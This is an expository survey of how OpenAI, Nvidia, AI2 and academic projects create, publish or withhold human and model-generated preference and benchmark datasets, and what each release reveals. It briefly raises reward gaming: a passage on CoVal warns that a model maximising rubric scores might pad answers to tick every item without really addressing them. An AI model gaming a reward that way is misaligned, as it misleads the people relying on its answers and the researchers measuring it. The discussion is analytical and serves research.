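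OpenAI released this data even though it was expensive. The labellers were largely PhD students in mathematics and physics, whom OpenAI paid somewhat more than they would earn as teaching assistants. Lightman gave the cost as a reason to share the labels, since the expense would otherwise keep other researchers from studying the method. The solutions they labelled came from GPT-4. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had declined to say how it built GPT-4's dataset, citing competition and safety. So high cost and a connection to a current product did not always prevent a release.

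Mathematics labels were probably easier to release than chat preferences. Whether a factorisation is correct doesn't depend on OpenAI's views on politics, refusals or tone, so a rival couldn't use the labels to learn how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave. The problems came from a public collection, so there were no customers' messages to protect, and the labels contain no dangerous instructions. These reasons for the release are inferences, as Lightman explained only that researchers study mathematics because an answer key makes it much easier to test a model.

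PRM800K is also less clearly alignment data than a set of chat comparisons. Lightman argued that rewarding steps people can follow might make models safer as well as better at mathematics. A LessWrong post, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the experiments measured only ability and that the link between ability and safety was drawn by analogy.

Other developers have since found ways to do without many of these human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes later work that generated step labels automatically or used formal verification software. For *PRO-Step* (2026), researchers had a model label the steps of systems that search for information. They checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's labels.

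### From training data to tests

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed 12 datasets. The two least recently updated were its comparisons of summaries and of WebGPT's answers. Most of the others were tests. The list isn't complete, since PRM800K is on GitHub, but it shows a shift from training data towards tests.

Anthropic took a similar step in December 2022, when it published a large collection of test questions written by language models. The questions tested for traits such as a tendency to repeat users' political opinions back to them. Researchers could use the questions to detect this tendency in any chatbot, but not to find out which of Anthropic's training comparisons had encouraged it.

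The table lists some of the later evaluation datasets from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Dataset | Lab | Contents | How answers are judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (2024) | OpenAI | 4,326 short factual questions | A model compares them with a reference answer |
| HealthBench (2025) | OpenAI | 5,000 conversations about health | A model applies rubrics written by physicians |
| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | Google DeepMind | 1,000 questions selected from SimpleQA and corrected | A model compares them with a reference answer |
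| GDPval (2025) | OpenAI | 1,320 work tasks, of which 220 are public | Professionals compare them with a human's work |
| HealthBench Professional (2026) | OpenAI | Physicians' conversations with ChatGPT | Rubrics from three or more physicians |

HealthBench is the closest of these to alignment data, because it tests how a chatbot behaves as well as what it knows. OpenAI made it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and each conversation has its own rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Suppose a woman writes that one side of her father's face is drooping and asks whether they can wait until morning. An invented rubric might give 8 points for telling her to call an ambulance now and 4 for telling her to note when the symptoms began, and subtract 6 for suggesting aspirin. A response that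 suggested both the ambulance and aspirin would score 2 out of a possible 12.

The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to apply them and found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Models can still be unreliable where mistakes matter most. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models doubled their average scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average.

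Outsiders can read the rubrics to see what 262 physicians wanted from a chatbot. OpenAI has disclosed far less about the instructions it gives labellers for ChatGPT, which may differ from the rubrics.

For HealthBench Professional, physicians wrote the conversations with ChatGPT, so OpenAI didn't need to publish patients' chats. OpenAI chose examples that were difficult for its current models, according to an abstract on Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* page.

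OpenAI collected a good deal of preference data for GDPval but published mainly the tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). For the 220 public tasks, other professionals compared each model's work with a human's without being told which was which. Each model made three attempts per task and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so at typical wages the grading would cost roughly $90,000 to $170,000 per model.

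The graders also wrote detailed reasons for their choices. A developer could use these comparisons to train a reward model, and OpenAI trained one to imitate the graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. According to the paper, OpenAI released the prompts and reference files and offered the automated grader as an online service. The paper does not list the graders' comparisons or reasons as part of the release.

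### Why a lab might prefer to publish a test

With a published test, a lab can influence what other developers try to improve, and how they measure it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA partly in the hope of giving developers an incentive to train more reliable models. Their results show how much depends on the scoring:

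| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Main score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |

The main score is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower number) of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o beat Claude on this measure, but Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions, while GPT-4o almost always guessed. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one, as in the last column, Claude scores well above GPT-4o. The choice of formula therefore affects which model ranks higher, even if nobody chose it to favour OpenAI. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their main score can reward guessing and suggested penalising wrong answers instead, with the lab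 or user choosing the size of the penalty.

A popular test also gets a lab's work into its competitors' announcements. After OpenAI's SimpleQA became an industry standard, Google DeepMind built its own version. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong answers and a lot of repetition in the original, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They suspected that individual question writers had repeated themselves, but couldn't check because OpenAI hadn't released the writers' ID codes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the revised test, ahead of GPT-5. It had also led on the original, and its score changed only from 55.1 to 55.6, so the revision doesn't seem to have put it in front. Model reports can now use a Google test to compare products from several companies. *Thomson* (2026), for example, uses both SimpleQA Verified and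 Google's FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document.

Publishing a test can also help a competitor's marketing. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the public tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own test. Graders judged 47.6% of Claude's work to be as good as the human professional's or better. OpenAI still had something to gain from publishing, because the test drew attention to office work, a large potential market for every lab, and OpenAI's own models had improved steadily.

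The commercial benefit of publishing test scores may be shrinking as models get closer in performance. Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and the differences in their main test scores were too small to settle which one to use. People found the important differences by working with the models.

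A rival can learn little from a test about how a lab trains its models. A rival could learn from SimpleQA that OpenAI cared about factual errors. It could also learn what kinds of question GPT-4 got wrong, since writers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI responses was incorrect. It would not learn how OpenAI fixed the errors. A test can also be small enough for staff to check every record. OpenAI removed details that could identify the professionals behind GDPval's 220 public tasks, which is much easier than checking a million chat comparisons.

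### When a test becomes training data

A test's format doesn't prevent a developer from training on it. With HealthBench, a developer could have another model score its chatbot's responses against the physicians' rubrics, then use those scores in reinforcement learning instead of scores from a reward model. Researchers have developed this approach for subjects where software can't check the answer. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites both HealthBench and work on using rubrics as rewards.

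Published evaluation data differs from published training data partly in its intended use. Other developers could train on the thousands of expert judgements in OpenAI's HealthBench, but the benchmark doesn't show whether OpenAI trains on similar rubrics or how much weight it gives them.

Training on the test also makes its scores misleading. Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 tasks and memorises the answers to 20, including 10 it couldn't otherwise have solved. It will score 70, but on new work it will perform like a model that scores 60.

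OpenAI found evidence of this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had published in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions. In one case, Gemini produced the description and the exact code fix from the task's ID alone. Developers may have trained on the tasks unintentionally, because the tasks came from public software projects that many developers use as training data.

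OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended protecting published tests with passwords and including canary strings, unusual text that developers can search for when removing tests from their training data. It also said it would invest in privately written tests such as GDPval, most of whose 1,320 tasks remain unpublished. Labs therefore have a scientific reason to keep some evaluation data private, but outsiders then have to trust the results.

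### Asking the public about values, 2025

OpenAI has also released two small datasets about how people want chatbots to behave. Both come from the same group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, and they resemble chatbot preference data more closely than anything else in this section does.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the original study, which aimed to revise the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published the study in August 2025 with a dataset called Collective Alignment 1. It had put the Model Spec in the public domain that February, together with prompts for testing models against it.

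Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. Three of the responses came from a process designed to produce different points of view, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also rated a list of criteria for a good response, and could add their own. About a third of them lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

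The researchers then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and models used these disagreements to propose changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical.

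The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI notes that it had already trained the reasoning model on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how the model read the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from private preference data rather than from the document. Outsiders can reanalyse the participants' rankings, but without that private data they can't separate its influence from the Model Spec's.

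Participants also judged one conversation at a time, but a policy applies to millions. Someone might approve of a persuasive political message in a single chat without considering what would happen if a campaign generated a million of them. OpenAI gave this kind of risk as a reason for not simply adopting the majority's preferences.

### CoVal: the reasons behind a ranking, 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria from the same study. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted *CoVal* to show why people preferred a response, which a ranking alone doesn't show. After removing unusable entries, they had 986 prompts and about 15,000 rubric items. Participants rated each item from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things a response should avoid.

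The full version keeps contradictory items. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants wanted the response to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also to include relevant Islamic context. Researchers can use such items to study disagreement, but no response could satisfy them all. A shorter version, CoVal-core, has up to four compatible items per prompt, which models helped to select and rewrite. The core items for the Senegal prompt are to keep a neutral tone, give sourced facts, mention gender equality and use simple analogies, and they leave out the conflicting requests about religion.

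To score a response with the full version, the researchers add up the weights of the items it satisfies and divide the total by the highest achievable score for that prompt. An item's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An item that 16 people rated 6 on average has a weight of 12, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. An item that one participant wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10.

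The researchers tested these scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. Each person ranked three responses: the original favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the rubric, and a version rewritten to be clearer and more helpful in general. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ordering about 75% of the time. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that the scores predict what any one person wants.

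Even so, researchers can learn things from CoVal that they couldn't learn from a preference label. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5's thinking version satisfied all four core items. Its chat version missed two, because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love or supply a short script with conversation starters. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't push parents to express unconditional love can remove that item and recalculate the scores.

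Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, though they also suggest controlled training experiments. They warn that a model trained to maximise its scores might write long answers that mention every item without addressing any of them well, and might pick up the participants' prejudices.

These datasets differ from the private comparisons OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in nearly every respect that matters to a competitor:

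| | Collective Alignment 1 and CoVal | InstructGPT's comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Revising the Model Spec and studying disagreement | Training a model for customers |
| Prompts | About 1,000 synthetic ones on contested subjects | 33,207, mostly from customers |
| Responses | Mostly made to represent different opinions | Written by the models OpenAI was developing |
| Judges | About 1,000 members of the public, giving their own views | About 40 contractors, following guidelines |

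The survey differs from Anthropic's 2022 release mainly in the range of its prompts. A thousand people ranking up to 20 sets of four responses could produce as many as 120,000 pairwise comparisons, not far below the 162,000 in Anthropic's release. But those comparisons cover only about 1,000 prompts, far too few to represent what people ask a chatbot to do. Nearly half of the customers' prompts for InstructGPT asked it to write something, and it is hard to predict from people's views on contested values which cover letter or birthday poem they would prefer.

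The small number of prompts is an advantage for studying disagreement. An average of nearly 17 people responded to each one, so researchers can see whether a split reflects one careless participant or a real division of opinion. The commercial risk was also low, because a rival can read all 15,000 items without learning what OpenAI pays its labellers to reward. OpenAI didn't tell participants what a good response was, and it states beside CoVal's examples that the rubrics reflect participants' views and not its own.

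## Why does Nvidia publish preference data?

Nvidia makes chips for training and running AI models, and since November 2023 it has also published human judgements of chatbot responses. Its 2025 dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons. Scale AI supplied the labellers for about four-fifths of them, although its standard contract forbids customers from publishing the labellers' work without Scale's consent. Nvidia's releases are therefore a good test of how serious the obstacles to publication are.

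### From ratings to comparisons, 2023–2024

Nvidia started the series because it was unhappy with the public data it had been training on. Some responses in Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers, were inaccurate, incoherent or too long. The volunteers had also written few prompts, such as requests for summaries, that included long reference texts.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first replacement. Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and Nvidia generated the rest from templates. One of Nvidia's own models wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 labellers in the United States rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

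The separate ratings give some idea of why labellers found a response helpful. Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness (1 would be a perfect match), while verbosity had only 0.26. A reward model trained only on "chosen" and "rejected" labels can learn that long answers tend to be chosen without learning that they were chosen because they were correct.

HelpSteer contains ratings but no direct comparisons, so two responses can both get a 3 for helpfulness even though one is better. Nvidia's next dataset, HelpSteer2, also began as ratings, but in October 2024 the company added 9,125 comparisons of the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, labellers consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Labellers also explained each choice in writing. The researchers believed that no earlier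 general-purpose public dataset had included such explanations from people.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (2023) | 37,120 responses | About 200 US labellers | Five ratings per response |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 9,125 comparisons | Usually three to five labellers per comparison | Strength of preference and a written reason |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 labellers in 77 countries or regions, three to five per comparison | Strength of preference and a written reason |

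### How Nvidia made HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts from real chatbot conversations. The general and science prompts came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication, and the code and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users had shared their own chats. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The models ranged in size from Google's Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, to Nvidia's Nemotron 4, with 340 billion.

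Three to five labellers judged each pair of responses independently. They gave −3, −2 or −1 if the first response was much better, better or slightly better, and 3, 2 or 1 if the second was. There was no zero, so they had to choose one unless they thought neither was valid. They could look up facts with a search engine but couldn't use AI tools.

Scale AI managed the labellers for 18,638 general comparisons, 8,857 about code and 4,918 about science. The translation company Translated managed the labellers for 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages. Labellers needed a relevant degree to judge science and work experience in software engineering to judge code.

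Nvidia then combined the judgements by averaging the three scores closest together and rounding the result. Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread didn't rise. The first response says the yeast was probably old and explains how to test it, and the second lists ten possible causes. If five labellers give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the three scores kept are −2, −2 and −1. Their average is −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the published label is "Response 1 is better".

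Nvidia discards a pair of responses if the three closest labeller scores span more than two points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. Nvidia also discards a pair if even one labeller called both responses invalid. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 span only two points, so Nvidia keeps the pair, but their average rounds to zero, which makes it a tie. Nvidia publishes ties but doesn't train reward models on them.

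The filter makes labellers seem to agree more than they did. Two of the five preferred the second answer about bread, but the final label records a clear win for the first. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the raw scores was only 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dropping outliers and disputed samples raised it to 0.843, and dropping ties raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, also after filtering. Clean labels are useful for training a reward model, but researchers who want to know where people disagree would learn more from the samples Nvidia threw out.

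Nvidia also published its guidelines for labellers, which frontier labs now rarely do. The guidelines told labellers to skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, for unsafe content or for text that might be under copyright. This applied to fiction too, so labellers had to skip a novelist's question about how a character could build a bomb. They would probably have had to skip even the tenant's question about faded paint, because it asks for legal advice. These rules made the dataset much safer to publish, but they also removed most of the cases in which an assistant has to weigh helpfulness against harm. HelpSteer3-Preference is therefore a poor substitute for the conversations about harm that Anthropic released in 2022.

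### What the comparisons achieved in 2025

Nvidia tested its reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model prefers a correct response to one with an error added, even when the wrong one is longer or more heavily formatted. JudgeBench measures whether it picks the correct answer to questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. In 2025, reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The best previously published scores were 70.1% and 64.3%.

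Those two scores come from different reward models, one trained on the multilingual comparisons alone and the other on everything else. When Nvidia trained the same starting model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on the older HelpSteer2-Preference, the resulting model scored 77.3% and 68.6%. The new comparisons therefore added about five points on each test, and the newer starting model may account for much of the rest of the improvement.

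Nvidia also weighted each preference by its strength, multiplying the usual training loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" label counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With scores of 1.2 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the loss would be 0.37 for a "slightly better" label and 1.11 for a "much better" one.

Wang and colleagues got higher scores from generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. These models reached 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench when the researchers averaged 32 attempts. Even one attempt takes over 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward model's score, which is a drawback for RLHF.

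The two ordinary reward models, one English and one multilingual, each picked the correct response about 85% of the time when both responses were short. When the wrong response was longer, the multilingual model was right 78.3% of the time and the English model only 59.8%. The two sets of comparisons differ in vendor, language and source of prompts, and any of these might explain the gap. Because the data are public, other researchers can investigate the cause.

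Nvidia's multilingual reward model scored higher on RM-Bench than its English one but was less effective for training. Nvidia used each to train Llama 3.3 70B and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The English reward model raised Llama's score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Malik and colleagues found a similar mismatch between benchmark scores and training results at AI2.

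### How Nvidia got permission

Nvidia's catalogue page for *HelpSteer3* describes the dataset as a partnership with Scale AI and Translated, released under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that lets anyone use the data commercially if they credit the source. Scale must have agreed to this, and it may have seen a benefit for itself. It now sells a service that customises open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, for businesses and government agencies, according to its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026).

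OpenAI's terms of use were another obstacle because they forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. In 2023, Wang and colleagues quoted this rule as a reason to pay people for ratings instead of asking GPT-4. They thought training on GPT-4's output could lead to lawsuits and doubted that anyone could truly open-source data that GPT-4 had labelled.

The rule caused more trouble in 2025, because the conversations in WildChat and ShareGPT are full of ChatGPT's replies. Nvidia kept the users' messages and had the models in its own pool write new replies. A user's next message may not fit the new reply. For example, if ChatGPT had suggested three names for a cat and the user answered "I like the third one", that answer would make no sense after a new reply with only two names. The researchers read about a hundred of the rewritten conversations before labelling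 began and judged the problem rare.

Nvidia also needed the right to publish the other models' responses. It chose models licensed for commercial use, but it needed a special contract for two from the French developer Mistral, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2. The contract let Nvidia use their responses and release them under a licence that allows commercial use. A frontier lab that publishes comparisons of its own model's responses wouldn't need anyone else's permission to release those responses.

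The cost was probably modest for a large company. Three to five judgements on each of 40,476 pairs makes roughly 121,000 to 202,000 judgements, which would cost about $120,000 to $2 million at Lambert's price of $1 to $10 each. This estimate excludes discarded samples and any extra pay for experts.

### Why a chipmaker might give data away

Nvidia may sell more chips if free preference data encourages start-ups to train models. Economists call products like data and chips complements, meaning that people tend to buy more of one when the other becomes cheaper. If a start-up uses Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference to build a chatbot that takes customers from ChatGPT, OpenAI loses money, but Nvidia can sell chips to both companies.

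Nvidia makes it easy to use the data with its other products. *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) shows built-in support for HelpSteer3 in NeMo RL, Nvidia's free software for post-training. Some outside developers seem interested in the data and the software together. The technical report for *Motif 3* (2026), a model from another developer, cites Nvidia's main collection of post-training data, as well as NeMo RL and NeMo Gym, a library of training environments.

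Nvidia released that collection, Nemotron-Posttraining-v3, with a 550-billion-parameter model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It also released the model's weights, training recipe and reinforcement learning environments, and the reward model it had used for RLHF. In October it released more post-training datasets with two smaller models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

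Much of Nvidia's newer training data is generated by models. To make chat demonstrations for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia took opening prompts from public collections such as WildChat and had GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, write several responses to each. A reward model then picked the best. Human preferences influence such a demonstration only through the reward model, so outsiders can't tell from the demonstration whose preferences the reward model reflects.

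Some of this data would help Nvidia's chip business directly. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 100,000 examples of writing, repairing and speeding up programs in CUDA, its system for programming its chips. A model that is good at CUDA makes those chips easier to use. Nvidia also publishes versions of its models in NVFP4, a compact number format it developed, and advertises how fast they run on its GB200 chips.

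In a press release on December 1, 2026, Nvidia said its new open models would "advance U.S. technology leadership". Kari Briski, its vice president for open models and software, said that companies could use Nvidia's models, training datasets and tools for their own post-training while keeping their data on their own infrastructure, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). This benefits Nvidia, which sells hardware for running the models. Wang and colleagues hoped that HelpSteer3-Preference would support more transparent research into alignment.

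The commercial explanation is a plausible inference from Nvidia's business, but making chips isn't enough to lead a company to release preference data. Google also designs AI chips and rents them to other developers, yet it hasn't released the preference data behind Gemini. This may be because Google earns money from Gemini, while Nvidia gives Nemotron away.

### Reputation, recruitment and Nvidia's own models

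Nvidia's researchers also have professional reasons to publish. Wang and colleagues presented HelpSteer3-Preference in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A private dataset would have been much harder to publish there. The wish for a good paper may also have affected the timing of an earlier release. Nvidia collected the HelpSteer2 comparisons alongside the ratings but published the ratings first. Wang and colleagues explain that they had lacked the resources to run experiments showing that the comparisons were valuable.

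Open research may also help Nvidia recruit, though the evidence is thin. One researcher worked on HelpSteer2-Preference as an intern from Georgia Tech, and HelpSteer3-Preference lists Nvidia as their only affiliation. But internships often lead to jobs even at companies that publish nothing.

There is much better evidence that Nvidia needed the data for its own models. It trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, some model-generated safety data, and the commercially usable part of a public dataset from LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses. It reused the same mixture for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). This need explains why Nvidia paid for the comparisons but not why it published them, since Meta needed comparisons just as much for Llama 2 and kept them private even though it gave the model away.

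These reasons can all be true at once. Nvidia needed the comparisons anyway, its researchers could write papers about them, and a rival developer that used them was also a potential customer. OpenAI and Anthropic share the first two reasons to some degree, but other developers are mainly their competitors rather than potential customers.

### What Nvidia keeps back

Nvidia is less open about its latest preference data than about HelpSteer3. It trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on HelpSteer3, LMArena votes and "some more recently collected human preference data". That description leaves out how many new comparisons there were, who made them and whether they are public. Nvidia reports using more training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra's reward model, but its account of the training doesn't name the datasets.

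Other parts of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data also came from private sources. Some of the science problems came from what Nvidia calls an internal proprietary dataset, and data vendors helped prepare questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Nvidia also used internal tests to find weaknesses in the model's conversation, then collected data to correct them. A competitor could learn a good deal from those tests about what Nvidia wants its models to do.

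Nvidia has been more explicit about holding data back in robotics. In November 2026 it released 100,000 of its million hours of video and movement data from people doing tasks by hand, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei, a robotics specialist, sees this as a commercial decision that gives universities and small teams enough data to train useful models while Nvidia keeps the rest for itself. Nvidia develops its own robot models, so it may have more to lose from sharing robotics data than chatbot data.

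## How did AI2, universities and volunteers build open alternatives?

Most universities and volunteer projects couldn't pay people to compare tens of thousands of responses, as Nvidia could, so they looked for cheaper judgements. Some recruited unpaid contributors or collected votes that people had already cast online. Others had a model do the judging, which became the usual method at the research institute AI2. A few later projects went back to paying people, because they wanted to study how people disagree.

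### Unpaid volunteers

In 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations for OpenAssistant, a project to make a free equivalent of the data that labs collect to train chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) argued that a few labs' control of good data was holding back alignment research. The volunteers, who knew their work would be public, completed over 625,000 small tasks. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and people wrote about 95% of the messages, including most of the assistant's replies.

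OpenAssistant stores its conversations as trees. Suppose a volunteer asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Three other volunteers, playing the assistant, each write an answer, and several more rank them. Someone playing the user can then reply to any answer, and that reply can also get several answers. Any path from the opening question down to a later message is a complete conversation. The project merged conflicting rankings with a voting method that builds an overall order from head-to-head results.

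The organisers split the work into small tasks, so a volunteer who left after five minutes still contributed something. But so many people wanted to write opening questions that the organisers had to choose which questions to continue by lottery. At publication, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees consisted of a single prompt, and only 10,968 were complete.

Volunteers earned points when others ranked their answers highly and lost points for spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints. The organisers published their full guidelines for contributors and a separate file of the messages they had filtered out as spam.

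The contributors were not typical chatbot users. Of the 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. A small number of enthusiasts produced much of the data. English was the most common language. Spanish came second because well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community had publicised the project. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that some volunteers had used automated tools to write their messages.

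The comparisons were less useful for RLHF than the organisers had hoped. Volunteers had ranked answers written by people, but a reward model has to score answers written by a language model. RLHF raised a 30-billion-parameter model's chat-quality rating from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues thought the mismatch might partly explain why RLHF had helped less than it had at OpenAI, and they planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers.

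### Votes already cast on Reddit

Stanford researchers used Reddit votes to assemble 385,563 comparisons without asking anyone to judge answers for them. Their dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, draws on 18 Reddit forums on subjects from baking to legal advice. Each record contains a question, two comments that answer it, and each comment's score from users' upvotes and downvotes.

Early comments get more views and so more votes, which means a higher score alone doesn't show that readers preferred a comment. Suppose one person answers a question at 9:00 and another at 11:00. If the later comment has 65 points and the earlier one has 40, the researchers record a preference for the later one, because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores are reversed, they discard the pair, because the extra two hours could explain the entire difference.

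This rule leaves other biases in place. Reddit shows a comment's score to everyone, and people are more likely to vote for a comment that already has a high score. The more popular comment may also be less accurate. The researchers suggest training on pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score, since these give a clearer signal. Meta counted far fewer Stanford comparisons when it trained Llama 2, perhaps because it had filtered them similarly. Preferences also transfer badly between subjects, so a reward model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars.

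Reddit votes are free to collect, but using them is legally uncertain. The researchers scraped Reddit under its terms for software developers, without an agreement with the company, and Reddit's users own their comments. The researchers say Anthropic had also scraped Reddit for preferences, using a different method, but hadn't made the data public. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor with more than a million examples, adds data from Stack Exchange.

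### GPT-4 as the judge

By late 2023 researchers could have a model judge as many responses as they could pay for. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group led from Tsinghua University used GPT-4 to produce 340,025 comparisons. By the group's count, that was about 19 times as many as in OpenAssistant and nearly three times as many as in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

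UltraFeedback took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and sent each one to four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of each score and had to give a reason for every score it assigned. A response scoring 5, 4, 4 and 5 averages 4.5, so it beats one scoring 4, 3, 4 and 4, which averages 3.75. Six pairs per prompt would give 383,802 comparisons, and the actual total is lower, probably mostly because of ties.

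At Lambert's prices for 2026, this many comparisons would cost at least $340,000 from people and less than $3,400 from a frontier model. The actual bill was probably well above $3,400, because GPT-4 cost more to use in 2023 and also wrote a separate critique of each of the 255,864 responses.

To check GPT-4's judgments, three students compared 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time, because ties were allowed. Even so, Cui and colleagues warn that a judging model may favour answers because of their position, length or style, and a model trained on its labels would learn the same biases. They tried to weaken the link between style and quality by including several sizes of model from the same family, so that similar writing would sometimes be rated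 higher and sometimes lower.

GPT-4 also had trouble judging reasoning. On mathematics, logic and coding tasks, it scored the researchers' model as losing more often and tying less often than human judges did. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to the human judgements.

The researchers combined the data with public human comparisons to build a reward model and train a 13-billion-parameter chatbot. Its average win rate against two OpenAI models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged both these tests and the training data, so the gain could partly reflect its preferences. On a smaller sample, people gave the trained chatbot a win rate of 64.3%, close to the 67.3% GPT-4 gave it, which suggests that using GPT-4 as the judge had not inflated the scores by much.

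### How AI2 made preference data for Tülu 3

AI2 adapted this method in 2024 for Tülu 3, a family of chatbots that it trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and published all of the post-training data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on a leading chatbot ranking had publicly available post-training data.

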